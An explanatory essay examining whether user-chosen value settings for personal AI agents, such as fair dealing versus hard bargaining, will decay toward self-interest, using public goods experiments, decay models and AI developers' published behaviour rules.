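# Will AI value settings chosen by users decay toward self-interest?

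## What can users set, and when is a prosocial setting a contribution to a public good?

A value setting is a user's choice about how an AI system weighs that user's interests against those of other people, or against a safety rule. The choice matters most for personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book an appointment at a clinic with too few slots and to sell an old car. The user can tell it to press every advantage, which might mean holding four slots until the user has picked one and not mentioning the car's worn clutch unless a buyer asks. The user can also tell it to deal fairly, by holding one slot and mentioning the clutch. Fair dealing here is a prosocial setting, one where the user gives something up and other people benefit. Pressing every advantage is a selfish setting, one that serves only the user, however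 much it harms others.

Economists have studied similar choices for decades, in experiments where each participant decides how much to pay into a common pot. Payments usually fall over successive rounds, because many people give only if others do and some never give. If value settings behave like those payments, a population that starts with considerate agents could end up with ruthless ones, even though most of its members would rather all the agents had stayed considerate. That depends largely on whether a prosocial setting is a contribution of this kind, and many are not.

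Personal agents are no longer rare. OpenAI launched its own, Dots, in September 2026 for its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's rival agent, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them use Muse regularly or let an agent haggle or compete for them. Still, a program with an email account and a credit card could do both errands in the example.

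### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Suppose the agents of two users bargain over a deal that is worth 100 to the pair (the figures are invented). If both deal fairly, they settle quickly and each user gets 50. If one presses every advantage and the other deals fairly, the hard bargainer's user gets 70 and the other gets 20; haggling eats the remaining 10. If both press, many deals fall through and each user averages 30. From the point of view of one user:

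| | The other agent deals fairly | The other agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| **My agent deals fairly** | R = 50 | S = 20 |
| **My agent presses** | T = 70 | P = 30 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation to exploit and P the punishment for mutual defection. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Pressing gives a user a higher payoff whether the other user cooperates (70 against 50) or presses (30 against 20). So two users who each look after themselves get 30 each, when both could have had 50. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating but all are better off if all cooperate.

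The order of the payoffs matters a lot here. If two hard bargainers wrecked so many deals that each averaged only 10, P would fall below S, and the best reply to a hard bargainer would be to give way. In this game, which game theorists call chicken, selfish settings spread only until hard bargainers meet each other too often, and some users keep dealing fairly for purely selfish reasons.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, sketch how users could get into such a game by configuring their agents. They start from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a bargainer can gain by handing the decision to someone with different incentives, usually someone less desperate to reach agreement. There are practical limits on how stubborn a human delegate one can find or create, but users can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh suggest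 modelling this as a two-stage game in which people first choose what their agents will pursue, and the agents then bargain over the surplus. They warn of a "race to the bottom", in which each user picks a tougher agent than the last and the toughness destroys the gains that the agents were bargaining over. They raise this as a possibility for economists to study and do not work out when it would happen. The contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken suggests that it depends on how much two stubborn agents lose when they meet.

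The clinic slots are a different case, because the people who benefit from one user's restraint are everybody else in the queue. The standard model for that is the public goods game. In a common version each of four players receives 20 units and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, whoever paid in. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, that player ends the round with

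20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.5 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

Each unit given therefore returns 0.5 to the giver and 2 to the group. If all four players give everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each ends with 40. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 120 and each player receives 30, so the three givers end with 30 and the fourth with 50. If only one player gives everything, that player ends with 10 and the others with 30. In each case, a player who cares only about money does better by keeping it. A person who contributes nothing, whatever others do, is called a free rider.

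This is a dilemma when each unit given returns less than one unit to the giver but more than one unit to the group. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version with an all-or-nothing choice. If the pot grows by half and each player gives either 20 or nothing, the payoffs are T = 35, R = 30, P = 20 and S = 15.

Group size matters more for AI settings than in the laboratory. If the pot still doubles but a thousand people share it, each unit given returns 0.002 to the giver, while the group still receives 2. Someone whose agent leaves three clinic slots free gets almost nothing back for doing so. Any benefit to that person comes from strangers' restraint, and they would get it even if their own setting were selfish.

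The car sale falls between the two games. Honesty about the clutch helps one buyer, not the public. But if strangers meet at random, fair dealing works much like contributing to a public good, since each user gives up a little in every encounter and receives whatever the other side's agent gives. The difference is that a user can in principle deal fairly with some people and harshly with others, or not deal with them at all, whereas nobody can keep a freed clinic slot from patients whose agents hoard slots.

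### Which settings pose a dilemma

Two questions sort value settings fairly well. The first is whether a user does better, in money, time or safety, with the prosocial setting or the selfish one if everyone else's setting stays the same. The second is whether the answer changes as more people choose the prosocial setting.

Some prosocial settings are contributions in the full sense of the public goods game. They benefit other people but leave the user worse off, however many others choose them, yet everyone may prefer a world where all users have the setting to one where none do. Examples include leaving clinic slots free for others, telling a one-time buyer about a fault in a car's clutch, and having a self-driving car put its passenger at risk to spare pedestrians.

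Other settings that look generous also benefit their users. An agent that asks before it deletes files or messages five hundred contacts protects its owner from mistakes as well as sparing the contacts. In the car sale, if the seller is a dealer with online reviews, disclosing the clutch problem also helps the dealer, because a buyer who discovers it later will warn other customers. Users have no reason to abandon such a setting when others do. If they drop it, they will do so out of ignorance or impatience, and better information may be enough to bring them back.

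A remaining group of settings benefits the user only if enough others choose the same setting. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, mention a technical standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol, which requires each agent to publish an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. A setting could make an agent show its card and deal only with agents that show theirs. While few agents carry cards, this setting cuts its user off from most of the market. Once nearly all do, an agent without a card finds few partners, so using a card is in the user's own interest. Economists call this a coordination problem. There is a tipping point between the two extremes, and a population can settle on either side of it.

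Cooperation unravels when people who contribute only if others do see contributions fall and contribute less themselves, which lowers contributions further. This is a worry mainly for settings that always require some sacrifice from their users. Use of a coordination setting can also collapse if a shock pushes it below the tipping point, but above that point each user has a selfish reason to keep it.

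So far the comparison has counted only material payoffs, and people care about more than those. Ao and Wu build this into a model with a single extra term. Some of the people in it are simply selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, people who cooperate when they expect others to; they get an additional benefit *b* from mutual cooperation, large enough that R + *b* exceeds T. Such a person does best to cooperate if the chance that the other side will cooperate is at least

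κ = (P − S) / (R + *b* − T + P − S).

With the payoffs from the bargaining table and a *b* of 30, κ is 10/20, or one half. This user finds fair dealing worthwhile if and only if they expect at least half of the people they meet to deal fairly. The choice is a dilemma in monetary terms but a coordination problem for this user. That explains how costly prosocial settings could be popular, and why support for them lasts only as long as users expect enough others to deal fairly. A selfish user in the same market has no such threshold and presses regardless.

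### What developers allow

What users can set depends on the companies that make the models. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The revision arranges the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Businesses that build applications on the models, called developers, direct those applications within the boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Most rules remain defaults, which apply until a user or developer changes them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports firm limits only where people need protection.

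The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI (2025) gives the full ranking in the October 2025 edition, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Root rules come first. Neither developers nor users can override them, and most are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can vary them, for example by the user's age. Developers' instructions rank third, users' instructions fourth, and guidelines last. A model may set a guideline aside if the context implies that it should. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. The Spec also contains user-level default rules, which only an explicit instruction can override.

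The root and system rules are a fixed floor, a minimum standard of AI behaviour that no user can switch off. The floor is low for present purposes, since neither holding four clinic slots nor driving a hard bargain within the law breaches it. Whether more should be fixed for everyone is a separate argument, but OpenAI has given its reasons for leaving a great deal open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of the social good would mean adjudicating morality at a very broad level. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model complies by providing the plan but violates the spec if it dwells on the need to justify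 the venture ethically. By the same standard, lecturing a user about the other patients in the queue would also be a violation.

Two changes in the October revision affect prosocial settings in opposite ways. Care is now one of the five values, and Newsroom America's summary explains it partly as attention to the circumstances of those affected, which is about as close as the Spec comes to a prosocial default. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. According to OpenAI's March post, this principle involves minimising irreversible actions, keeping actions proportionate to the objective, and reducing bad surprises. When an agent carries out tasks for a user, the side effects often fall on third parties. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but relayed the opinion of Claude Opus, an AI model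 made by Anthropic, that it changes nothing functionally, given what users could already do. That is probably right about the individual case, though a weaker default could still matter across millions of users.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of "principals" whose instructions count: the company itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. Ao and Wu describe the arrangement as similar to OpenAI's, with "hard constraints" that nobody can override and other behaviours that operators and users can adjust. Mowshowitz, however, reads OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as a text about character and virtue. Concern for other people might be harder to switch off when a developer has tried to train it in as character than when it is an overridable default. Anthropic warns that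 Claude may not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a user who picks a setting cannot be sure of getting it.

Google's controls look most like ordinary settings. Ao and Wu note that developers using the programming interface for Google's Gemini models can raise or lower the thresholds at which filters block harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, though Google always blocks certain core harms. But these controls are for developers, and they govern what the model will say rather than how it balances a user's interests against those of the other party to a deal. xAI, which makes the Grok models, emphasizes user control in its acceptable use policy, subject to legal, safety and other guardrails.

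### Instructions, prompts and the choice of product

In practice, users set an AI's values in less visible ways than through a setting that runs from selfish to prosocial. Few products offer such a setting, and none of these documents describes one.

The most direct setting is an instruction, typed for one task or stored for every task, such as "get me the lowest price" or "don't waste the seller's time". Instructions are easy to give and withdraw, and only the user and the provider need to know about them. They can also be vague. A user who writes "get me the best deal you can" may not have thought about the seller, and how the seller fares then depends on the model's defaults.

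The October revision of the Spec adds an explanation of how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An agent might gather from a year of requests that its owner likes to win, and bargain accordingly. That would not strictly be a value setting, since nobody chose it. OpenAI has set some limits on this kind of drift. User-level defaults such as truthfulness, unlike guidelines, yield only to explicit instructions, and a model should not adopt a perspective merely because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. The same rule now covers side effects, so an owner's taste for winning should not by itself permit an agent to ignore them.

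Businesses make many of the choices before users arrive. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that users may not be aware of them. A ticket agency could tell its agent to take whatever it can, giving its customers a selfish setting they hadn't asked for. It could also limit the agent to one seat per customer, and customers who wanted more would have to go elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in that edition that it gives developers broad latitude because those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". The company meant this as reassurance, but the same pressure would apply to developers whose restrictions protect people other than their customers.

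The remaining choice is which product to use, and this choice is central to Ao and Wu's model. Users in the model pick between a "moral" AI, called that only because it cannot defect, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. A user can instruct the unconstrained AI to cooperate every time, and the two products then behave identically. But that instruction gives other people little to rely on, because the user can change it before the next deal. If other people can see that a user has chosen the product that cannot defect, the choice works as a commitment, meaning a restriction on the user's own later choices that others can rely on.

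## Why do contributions to a public good usually decay?

Ao and Wu's conditional cooperators deal fairly as long as they expect enough other people to do the same. Economists have found similar people in the laboratory and have studied how they behave in repeated public goods games with free riders.

In the repeated game, the four players learn after each round what their group gave, then each receive another 20 tokens. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play ten such rounds. The students were anonymous and the groups changed every round, so no one could build a relationship with a particular partner. Each token given returned 0.4 tokens to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The students gave about 8 tokens on average at first, and the average then fell by roughly 0.6 of a token per round, with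 a decline in all six sessions. Each round, the students also guessed what the other three would give and earned a small payment for good guesses. The guesses fell too, but they nearly always stayed above actual contributions.

Fischbacher and Gächter cite more than twenty earlier papers that report the same decline in contributions. The decline is puzzling because most players don't act purely selfishly at the start, yet by the end they act much as selfish people would.

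### Who gives, and on what terms

Someone who cuts a contribution from 10 tokens to 5 may have become less willing to give, or may be just as willing as before but expect the others to give less. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these two explanations in an experiment with 44 students in groups of four. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. They also made one ordinary contribution without knowing what anyone else would do. A four-sided die then selected one member of each group. The other three paid their ordinary contributions, and the selected member paid the amount their table gave for the average of those three. Any entry could therefore cost the student real money. The game was played only once, so the students had no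 reputation to build, and anyone who cared only about money should have entered zero in all 21 rows.

Thirteen of the 44 students did that. Twenty-two, or half, were conditional cooperators, whose schedules had them giving more when the others gave more. Most of these chose to give less than the others, and only 12% of their entries were higher than what the others gave. Four matched the others exactly. Six more students stayed close to the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, a pattern that is hard to explain. The remaining three fitted no category.

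Later studies found different proportions, but conditional cooperators still outnumbered free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter put their 140 students through the same exercise and classified 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and tightened the definitions, which earlier researchers had applied inconsistently. They found the original results broadly stable, with conditional cooperation the most common pattern and free riding frequent. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, report that the average share of conditional cooperators in that review was 62%. In their own sample of 845 people, 76% were conditional cooperators and 10% were free riders.

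Unconditional cooperators, who contribute regardless of what others do, are rare in these counts, and their scarcity hurts the groups. The closest in the 2001 experiment was a student who contributed one token no matter what the others gave. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found eight among their 845 participants.

Most of the participants in these experiments were European students, but the willingness to cooperate is much more widespread. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment for real money with 101,123 people in 125 countries, in which about two-thirds chose to cooperate. Their choices depended partly on what they believed about others, and people around the world underestimated how cooperative others are. Conditional cooperators who make this mistake will match a level of giving lower than the real one.

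A person's type can also change with the game. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, players moved second in several different games, after seeing another person's choice, and most changed their strategy from one game to the next. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would have gained them little and when it would have cost the other player a lot. So a forecast about AI settings probably can't rely on a single share of conditional cooperators. More users should cooperate conditionally when a setting takes a few minutes of their time than when it costs them thousands of dollars on a house sale.

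### How imperfect matching drags the average down

Conditional cooperation alone does not make contributions decline. If everyone expected the others to give an average of 8 tokens and gave 8 themselves, their expectations would be confirmed and they could keep giving 8 indefinitely. The average falls only if people become more pessimistic about each other than the evidence warrants, or if they give less than they expect others to give.

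Fischbacher and Gächter could tell these apart because they had each student's contribution table, guesses and actual contributions. They first found that a student's new guess was close to a weighted average of the old guess (weight about 0.57) and what the others had just given (about 0.42). The weights add up to nearly one, so the students weren't becoming more pessimistic on their own. Taken literally, the small shortfall from one would have lowered contributions by at most 14% over the remaining nine rounds.

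The researchers then replaced the students with simulated players who started from the same contributions and met in the same groups. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected of others, contributions stayed near 8 tokens. When they acted partly on their expectations and partly on the students' tables, in the proportions that best fitted the real game, contributions fell almost exactly as they had in the laboratory. The decline started because the students tended to give a little less than they expected from others, and their expectations then fell because contributions were falling.

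In a further simulation, everyone followed the average rule from the tables, giving 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 of whatever the others gave. Contributions still declined, though they levelled off in the last rounds, where the real ones kept falling. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that free riders are not needed for cooperation to break down and only speed it up. The simulation does show that a mixture of types is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that free riders make little difference, because the average rule already includes their rows of zeros, which is one reason it produces such low contributions.

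A stripped-down model makes the roles of the different people easier to see. The numbers here are only an illustration. Let *A* be the average contribution in one round, as a share of what people could give. A share *u* of the group gives everything, whatever happens. A share *c* gives λ times the last average, where λ is the matching rate, and the rest give nothing. The next average is then

*A*′ = *u* + *c*λ*A*.

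Suppose *u* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for the free riders, and λ is 0.9. If the group starts at 0.70, the next average is 0.1 + 0.54 × 0.70, or about 0.48. The top row of the table continues this calculation. The other rows change one value at a time, except for the last, where everybody is a conditional cooperator.

| Group | First four averages | Settles near |
|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.1, *c* = 0.6, λ = 0.9 | 0.70, 0.48, 0.36, 0.29 | 0.22 |
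| Free riders replace the unconditional cooperators (*u* = 0) | 0.70, 0.38, 0.20, 0.11 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperators match exactly (λ = 1) | 0.70, 0.52, 0.41, 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Conditional cooperators replace the free riders (*c* = 0.9) | 0.70, 0.67, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Everyone is a conditional cooperator (*u* = 0, *c* = 1, λ = 0.9) | 0.70, 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 | 0 |

The average stops moving when *A* = *u* / (1 − *c*λ). If nobody gives unconditionally (*u* = 0) and *c*λ is even slightly below one, giving falls to zero from any starting point. A higher *c*λ slows the decline and increases how much other people give in response to the unconditional cooperators. In the top row, the unconditional cooperators supply 0.10, and the people who partly match them add 0.12.

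Exact matching helps surprisingly little here, because the conditional cooperators match an average that the free riders have already lowered. Replacing the free riders helps much more, but the average climbs towards 1 only with both changes.

The last row should worry anyone designing AI settings, because contributions still fall to zero without any free riders. The same decay would occur in a market of personal agents if each user set their agent to be slightly tougher than the agents it seemed to be meeting. This could happen even if no user wanted to exploit anyone and each believed they were only keeping up with the rest.

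The invented figures also imply more giving than the ones from Zurich. Under the average rule in the students' tables, giving would settle at about 1.7 tokens out of 20, or 8%. A *u* of 0.1 also looks high, given how few unconditional cooperators Burton-Chellew and colleagues found. Giving falls more slowly in real groups than in the model, though, because people revise their expectations only part of the way each round. If they close 40% of the gap between what they expected and what they saw, the distance to the resting level shrinks by 18% a round instead of 46%, but the resting level stays the same.

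This model has no tipping point, unlike the model for agents that deal only with agents carrying the same card. If a publicity campaign raised the average back to 0.70, the average would still fall to the same end point.

### Are the players kind, or confused?

The students' tables might reflect a misunderstanding of the game rather than how they want to treat other people. In the standard public goods game, keeping everything pays best whatever the others do. In many everyday joint efforts, helping is worthwhile only if others help too, as when pushing a stalled car. A selfish player who mistakes the game for that kind of effort will enter higher contributions in the table when others contribute more, just as a conditional cooperator would. After a few rounds this player notices that keeping the tokens pays better. On this reading, contributions fall because people are learning the game.

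As Fischbacher and Gächter recount, the economist James Andreoni showed in 1988 that cooperation resumed after a restart. This seemed to rule out the idea that contributions decay because players learn that giving is a mistake, and Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". But *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* offers another interpretation, that the rebound comes from a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. A selfish player who thinks that giving is profitable once others join in has a reason to try again whenever the game restarts.

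Playing with computers offers a cleaner test, because nobody can be fair to a program that gets nothing out of the game. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people playing with computers divided into the same types as they did with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. The study by Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin was a much larger version, in which 845 participants each filled in the contribution table twice, once for three human partners and once for three computers that would contribute at random. The instructions explained that only the participant would gain or lose from the game with the computers. Even so, 69% were conditional cooperators with the computers, against 76% with humans, and participants gave the computers 89% as much as they gave humans. Only 7%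 matched the humans' contributions and gave the computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

Small details of presentation also changed the answers. In one part of the study, some participants saw a table that was already filled in. Those whose table started with 20s gave humans an average of 8.7 tokens, while those whose table started with zeros gave 6.5, although changing the numbers took only a little typing. A settled preference for fairness shouldn't depend much on the starting numbers.

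These experiments concern the types. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, studied the decline itself. They had 616 people in Lausanne, mostly students, play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, and varied what each group saw after a round. Contributions fell from 49% of the endowment to 18% when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what their partners had given.

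The comparison with groups that saw both giving and earnings is more informative. Anyone who knows what the group gave can work out their own earnings, so the earnings figure is redundant for a player who understands the game. Adding it still sped up the decline by 1.5 percentage points a round. Seeing partners' giving seemed to matter much less. Contributions fell only 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw it than in groups that saw nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. Burton-Chellew and Guérin take this as strong evidence against the conditional cooperation explanation. That goes a bit far, because they had only 21 groups in the condition without information, and the estimate is imprecise enough to allow an effect of about two points a round, as large as any they found for earnings.

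The players' own answers are harder to dismiss. Only a quarter correctly said that the most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes. Burton-Chellew and West also favoured learning as the explanation in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), which used data from 237 published games.

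Defenders of conditional cooperation responded by testing whether cooperation remained when they tried to remove the confusion. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. The explanation had no statistically significant effect on the contribution tables, or on contributions and beliefs when the game was repeated. If confusion had been raising contributions, the explanation should have lowered them.

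Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training, then compared how they played with humans and with computers. This time the mix of types differed significantly between the two, and people gave more to humans. A player who was merely confused about the payoffs would have no reason to treat humans and computers differently. Wang and colleagues suggest that those who gave to the computers were mainly following social norms.

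Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, were unconvinced. They pointed out that in one of the two experiments, 74% of the trained players still wrongly answered an older question about whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. Some may have thought that their own choice could influence the others within the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cited an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a comprehension question after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the older, shorter training, so nobody can tell what effect the extra training had. Wang and colleagues answered both critiques, arguing in their *Reply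 to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

The evidence also conflicts on whether experience changes people's schedules. In half of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, students filled in the tables after ten rounds of declining contributions, and their schedules looked just like those of students who had not yet played. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a 2020 experiment by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral in which the preference for conditional cooperation weakened with experience.

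The contribution table probably exaggerates how many people want to match others out of fairness, though a good many probably do. The 62% in the pooled studies is better treated as the share of people who match others, whatever their motive. The decay model needs only the behaviour, so that would be enough if the behaviour held steady. Learning is a problem for the model because λ would fall as people found out what giving costs them.

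The two explanations imply that different kinds of information would weaken fair AI settings. If users respond to each other, a fair setting is at risk when they hear that other people's agents have become tougher. If they respond to their own results, a monthly statement of how much money fair dealing had cost them would weaken it, even if nobody knew what anyone else had chosen. Users of personal agents also have more to learn than students who have just read two pages of instructions, since hardly anyone knows how much honestly mentioning a worn clutch lowers the price of a car.

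### Fatigue and fresh starts

People may also tire of making an effort. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The lender gave loans to groups, typically of five people, and if a group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. Each borrower therefore had a reason to pay a little less than a fair share and let the others make it up. The records cover 1,589 groups and 7,108 borrowers, for whom a monthly repayment usually took about a quarter of the month's expected profit.

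Within a loan, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by about 2.2 percentage points a month. When a group took out its next loan, the share jumped by an average of 4.2 points, though the members and rules were largely the same. It then fell again, faster with each successive loan. The lender turned away the worst payers between loans, but the groups that lasted through five loans showed the same pattern.

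Sabin and colleagues argue that learning and strategy can't explain this, since the same people's effort kept recovering and declining under the same rules. The borrowers also didn't seem to be running out of money. Groups became slower to make any payment at all, even a partial one, and in interviews borrowers talked about becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Their effort was restored by a new loan together with a formal reminder from the lender's staff of what they owed each other. Because the two always came together, their effects can't be separated using the records.

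The finding complicates the distinction between dilemmas and coordination problems. Full repayment is in the borrowers' own interest if each expects the others to do their part, so a group that has reached full repayment should be able to sustain it, but many groups didn't. Similarly, a setting that is in each user's own interest once enough people use it could still lose users who stop bothering, if keeping it takes any effort. This fatigue is probably a smaller threat to a setting that a user chooses once than to a payment due every month.

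### An experiment that ran for a month

Most laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which is too short to show whether contributions fall to zero or level off above it, so researchers have had to extrapolate. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) noted in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that after more than half a century of experiments, the evidence on whether cooperation falls with experience was still inconclusive.

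For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had the same people play a prisoner's dilemma every weekday for four weeks. They recruited 113 participants online, and 94 lasted to the end. Each day the participants played 20 games of ten rounds, each game with a new, randomly chosen anonymous partner. In each round, both players got 5 if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1.

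At first, as usual, players learned that they could gain by defecting in the tenth round, when their partner could not retaliate. Then they came to expect this of each other and began defecting in the ninth round, and some in the eighth. But after about seven days, Mao and colleagues detected no further shift toward earlier first defection, and the pattern held for the remaining two weeks or so. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

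A minority whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators stopped the decline. Thirty-six of the 94 players cooperated in nearly every game until their partner defected, and they kept this up for the whole month. They retaliated within a game but started the next one, with a new stranger, by cooperating again. As a result, they earned clearly less than the others from the second day onwards. When asked why they did it, some mentioned the other person's welfare, some talked about fairness or guilt, and a few thought it would pay in the long run.

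Resilient cooperators can keep players who care only about money from defecting earlier and earlier. Suppose a selfish player is choosing whether to defect first in round nine or round ten. Defecting in round nine gains them 2 points against someone who plans to defect in round ten (7 + 3 instead of 5 + 3), but loses them 2 points against a resilient cooperator (7 + 3 instead of 5 + 7). For each round earlier that they start defecting, they lose another 2 points against every resilient cooperator they meet. If there are enough resilient cooperators, at some point defecting even earlier no longer increases the player's expected score.

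Mao and colleagues simulated repeated games with selfish players who learned from their past opponents. Without resilient cooperators, these players defected earlier and earlier, until they did so from the first round. When 40% of players were resilient cooperators, the start of defection settled at about round eight and stayed there for 4,000 games, ten times as long as the real experiment. Cooperation collapsed completely when the share of resilient cooperators was below about 10%, and rose steeply above that.

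These results are much more hopeful than the decay model, but they depend on having a partner who can stop cooperating in response to selfishness, which many uses of AI agents lack. In Mao and colleagues' games, selfish players cooperated for about eight rounds because their partner would otherwise have stopped cooperating with them. A patient whose agent hoards clinic slots has no such partner. The other patients can't withdraw their restraint from that person without withdrawing it from everyone, which is what conditional cooperators do when contributions decay. If ten per cent of users have resolutely considerate agents, they might therefore stabilise cooperation in a market where the same two agents deal with each other many times, but they might leave the clinic queue no better than it is in the model with a *u* of 0.1.

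Mao and colleagues note other limits. Cooperation started unusually high, at over 80% in the first round on the first day. The players could also have guessed that they would meet the same people again over the month, even though they couldn't recognise them. It is unclear whether resilience would survive among people who expect never to meet again.

The long experiment also showed that short ones can be misleading. More than 40% of the players looked like committed cooperators at first, but some of them began defecting after several days. One player described cooperating until the daily bonus shrank, then defecting in the tenth round, later in the ninth, and finally in the eighth. That player would have looked like a resilient cooperator in a single session. The contribution tables also come from single sessions, so they may overstate how many people would keep matching others after weeks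 of doing worse than them.

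## Does a setting that stays in place until someone changes it decay in the same way?

Players in a public goods game choose again every round, so those who are disappointed with the others contribute less right away. Someone who tells an agent to deal fairly may not look at that instruction again for years. They may hear that other people's agents have turned ruthless and resent it, but never get round to changing their own agent's instruction.

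### Slow revision and no revision

One more term in the decay model allows for this. Let *r* be the revision rate, the share of users who reconsider their setting in a given period. Those users respond to the last average as the laboratory players did, and everyone else keeps the setting they have:

*A*′ = (1 − *r*)*A* + *r*(*u* + *c*λ*A*).

Here *A* is the average level of prosocial behaviour across all the agents. If *r* is 1, everybody reconsiders every period and the model is the same as before. With the earlier invented figures (*u* = 0.1, *c* = 0.6, λ = 0.9), the average still ends at 0.22, because *r* cancels out once *A* stops moving, so *r* affects only the speed. If *r* is 1, the average covers half the distance to its end point in about one period. If one user in twenty reconsiders each month (*r* = 0.05), that takes about 30 months, or two and a half years. Many products won't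 last that long, but the decline continues if users carry their settings over to the next product.

The end point does change if some people never reconsider. Suppose that half of the users keep the default for as long as they have an agent. If the default is prosocial, these users add 0.5 to the average whatever happens. The other half settle at 0.1 + 0.54*A*, so

*A* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.54*A*),

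which gives about 0.75. If the default is selfish, the first 0.5 disappears and the average ends at about 0.07.

| Share of users who never revise | End point with a prosocial default | End point with a selfish default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The inert users also affect the active ones. When half the population stays on a prosocial default, the active half averages 0.51, compared with 0.22 when everyone revises, because the conditional cooperators match the population and the inert half limits how selfish it can become. A selfish default lowers the active half's average to 0.14 in the same way.

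The assumption that the inert half never reconsiders is strong. If they reconsidered once in ten years on average, the end point would be 0.22 again. But once the active users had settled, the remaining gap would halve only about every eleven years, so for most purposes the inert half can be treated as never reconsidering.

New users affect the average much like inert ones, since they start on the default. If newcomers replace departing users as fast as existing users reconsider, the average ends at 0.75 or 0.07, the same as when half the users never revise. Agents will therefore behave more like the default at a fast-growing company than at one whose customers have been there for years.

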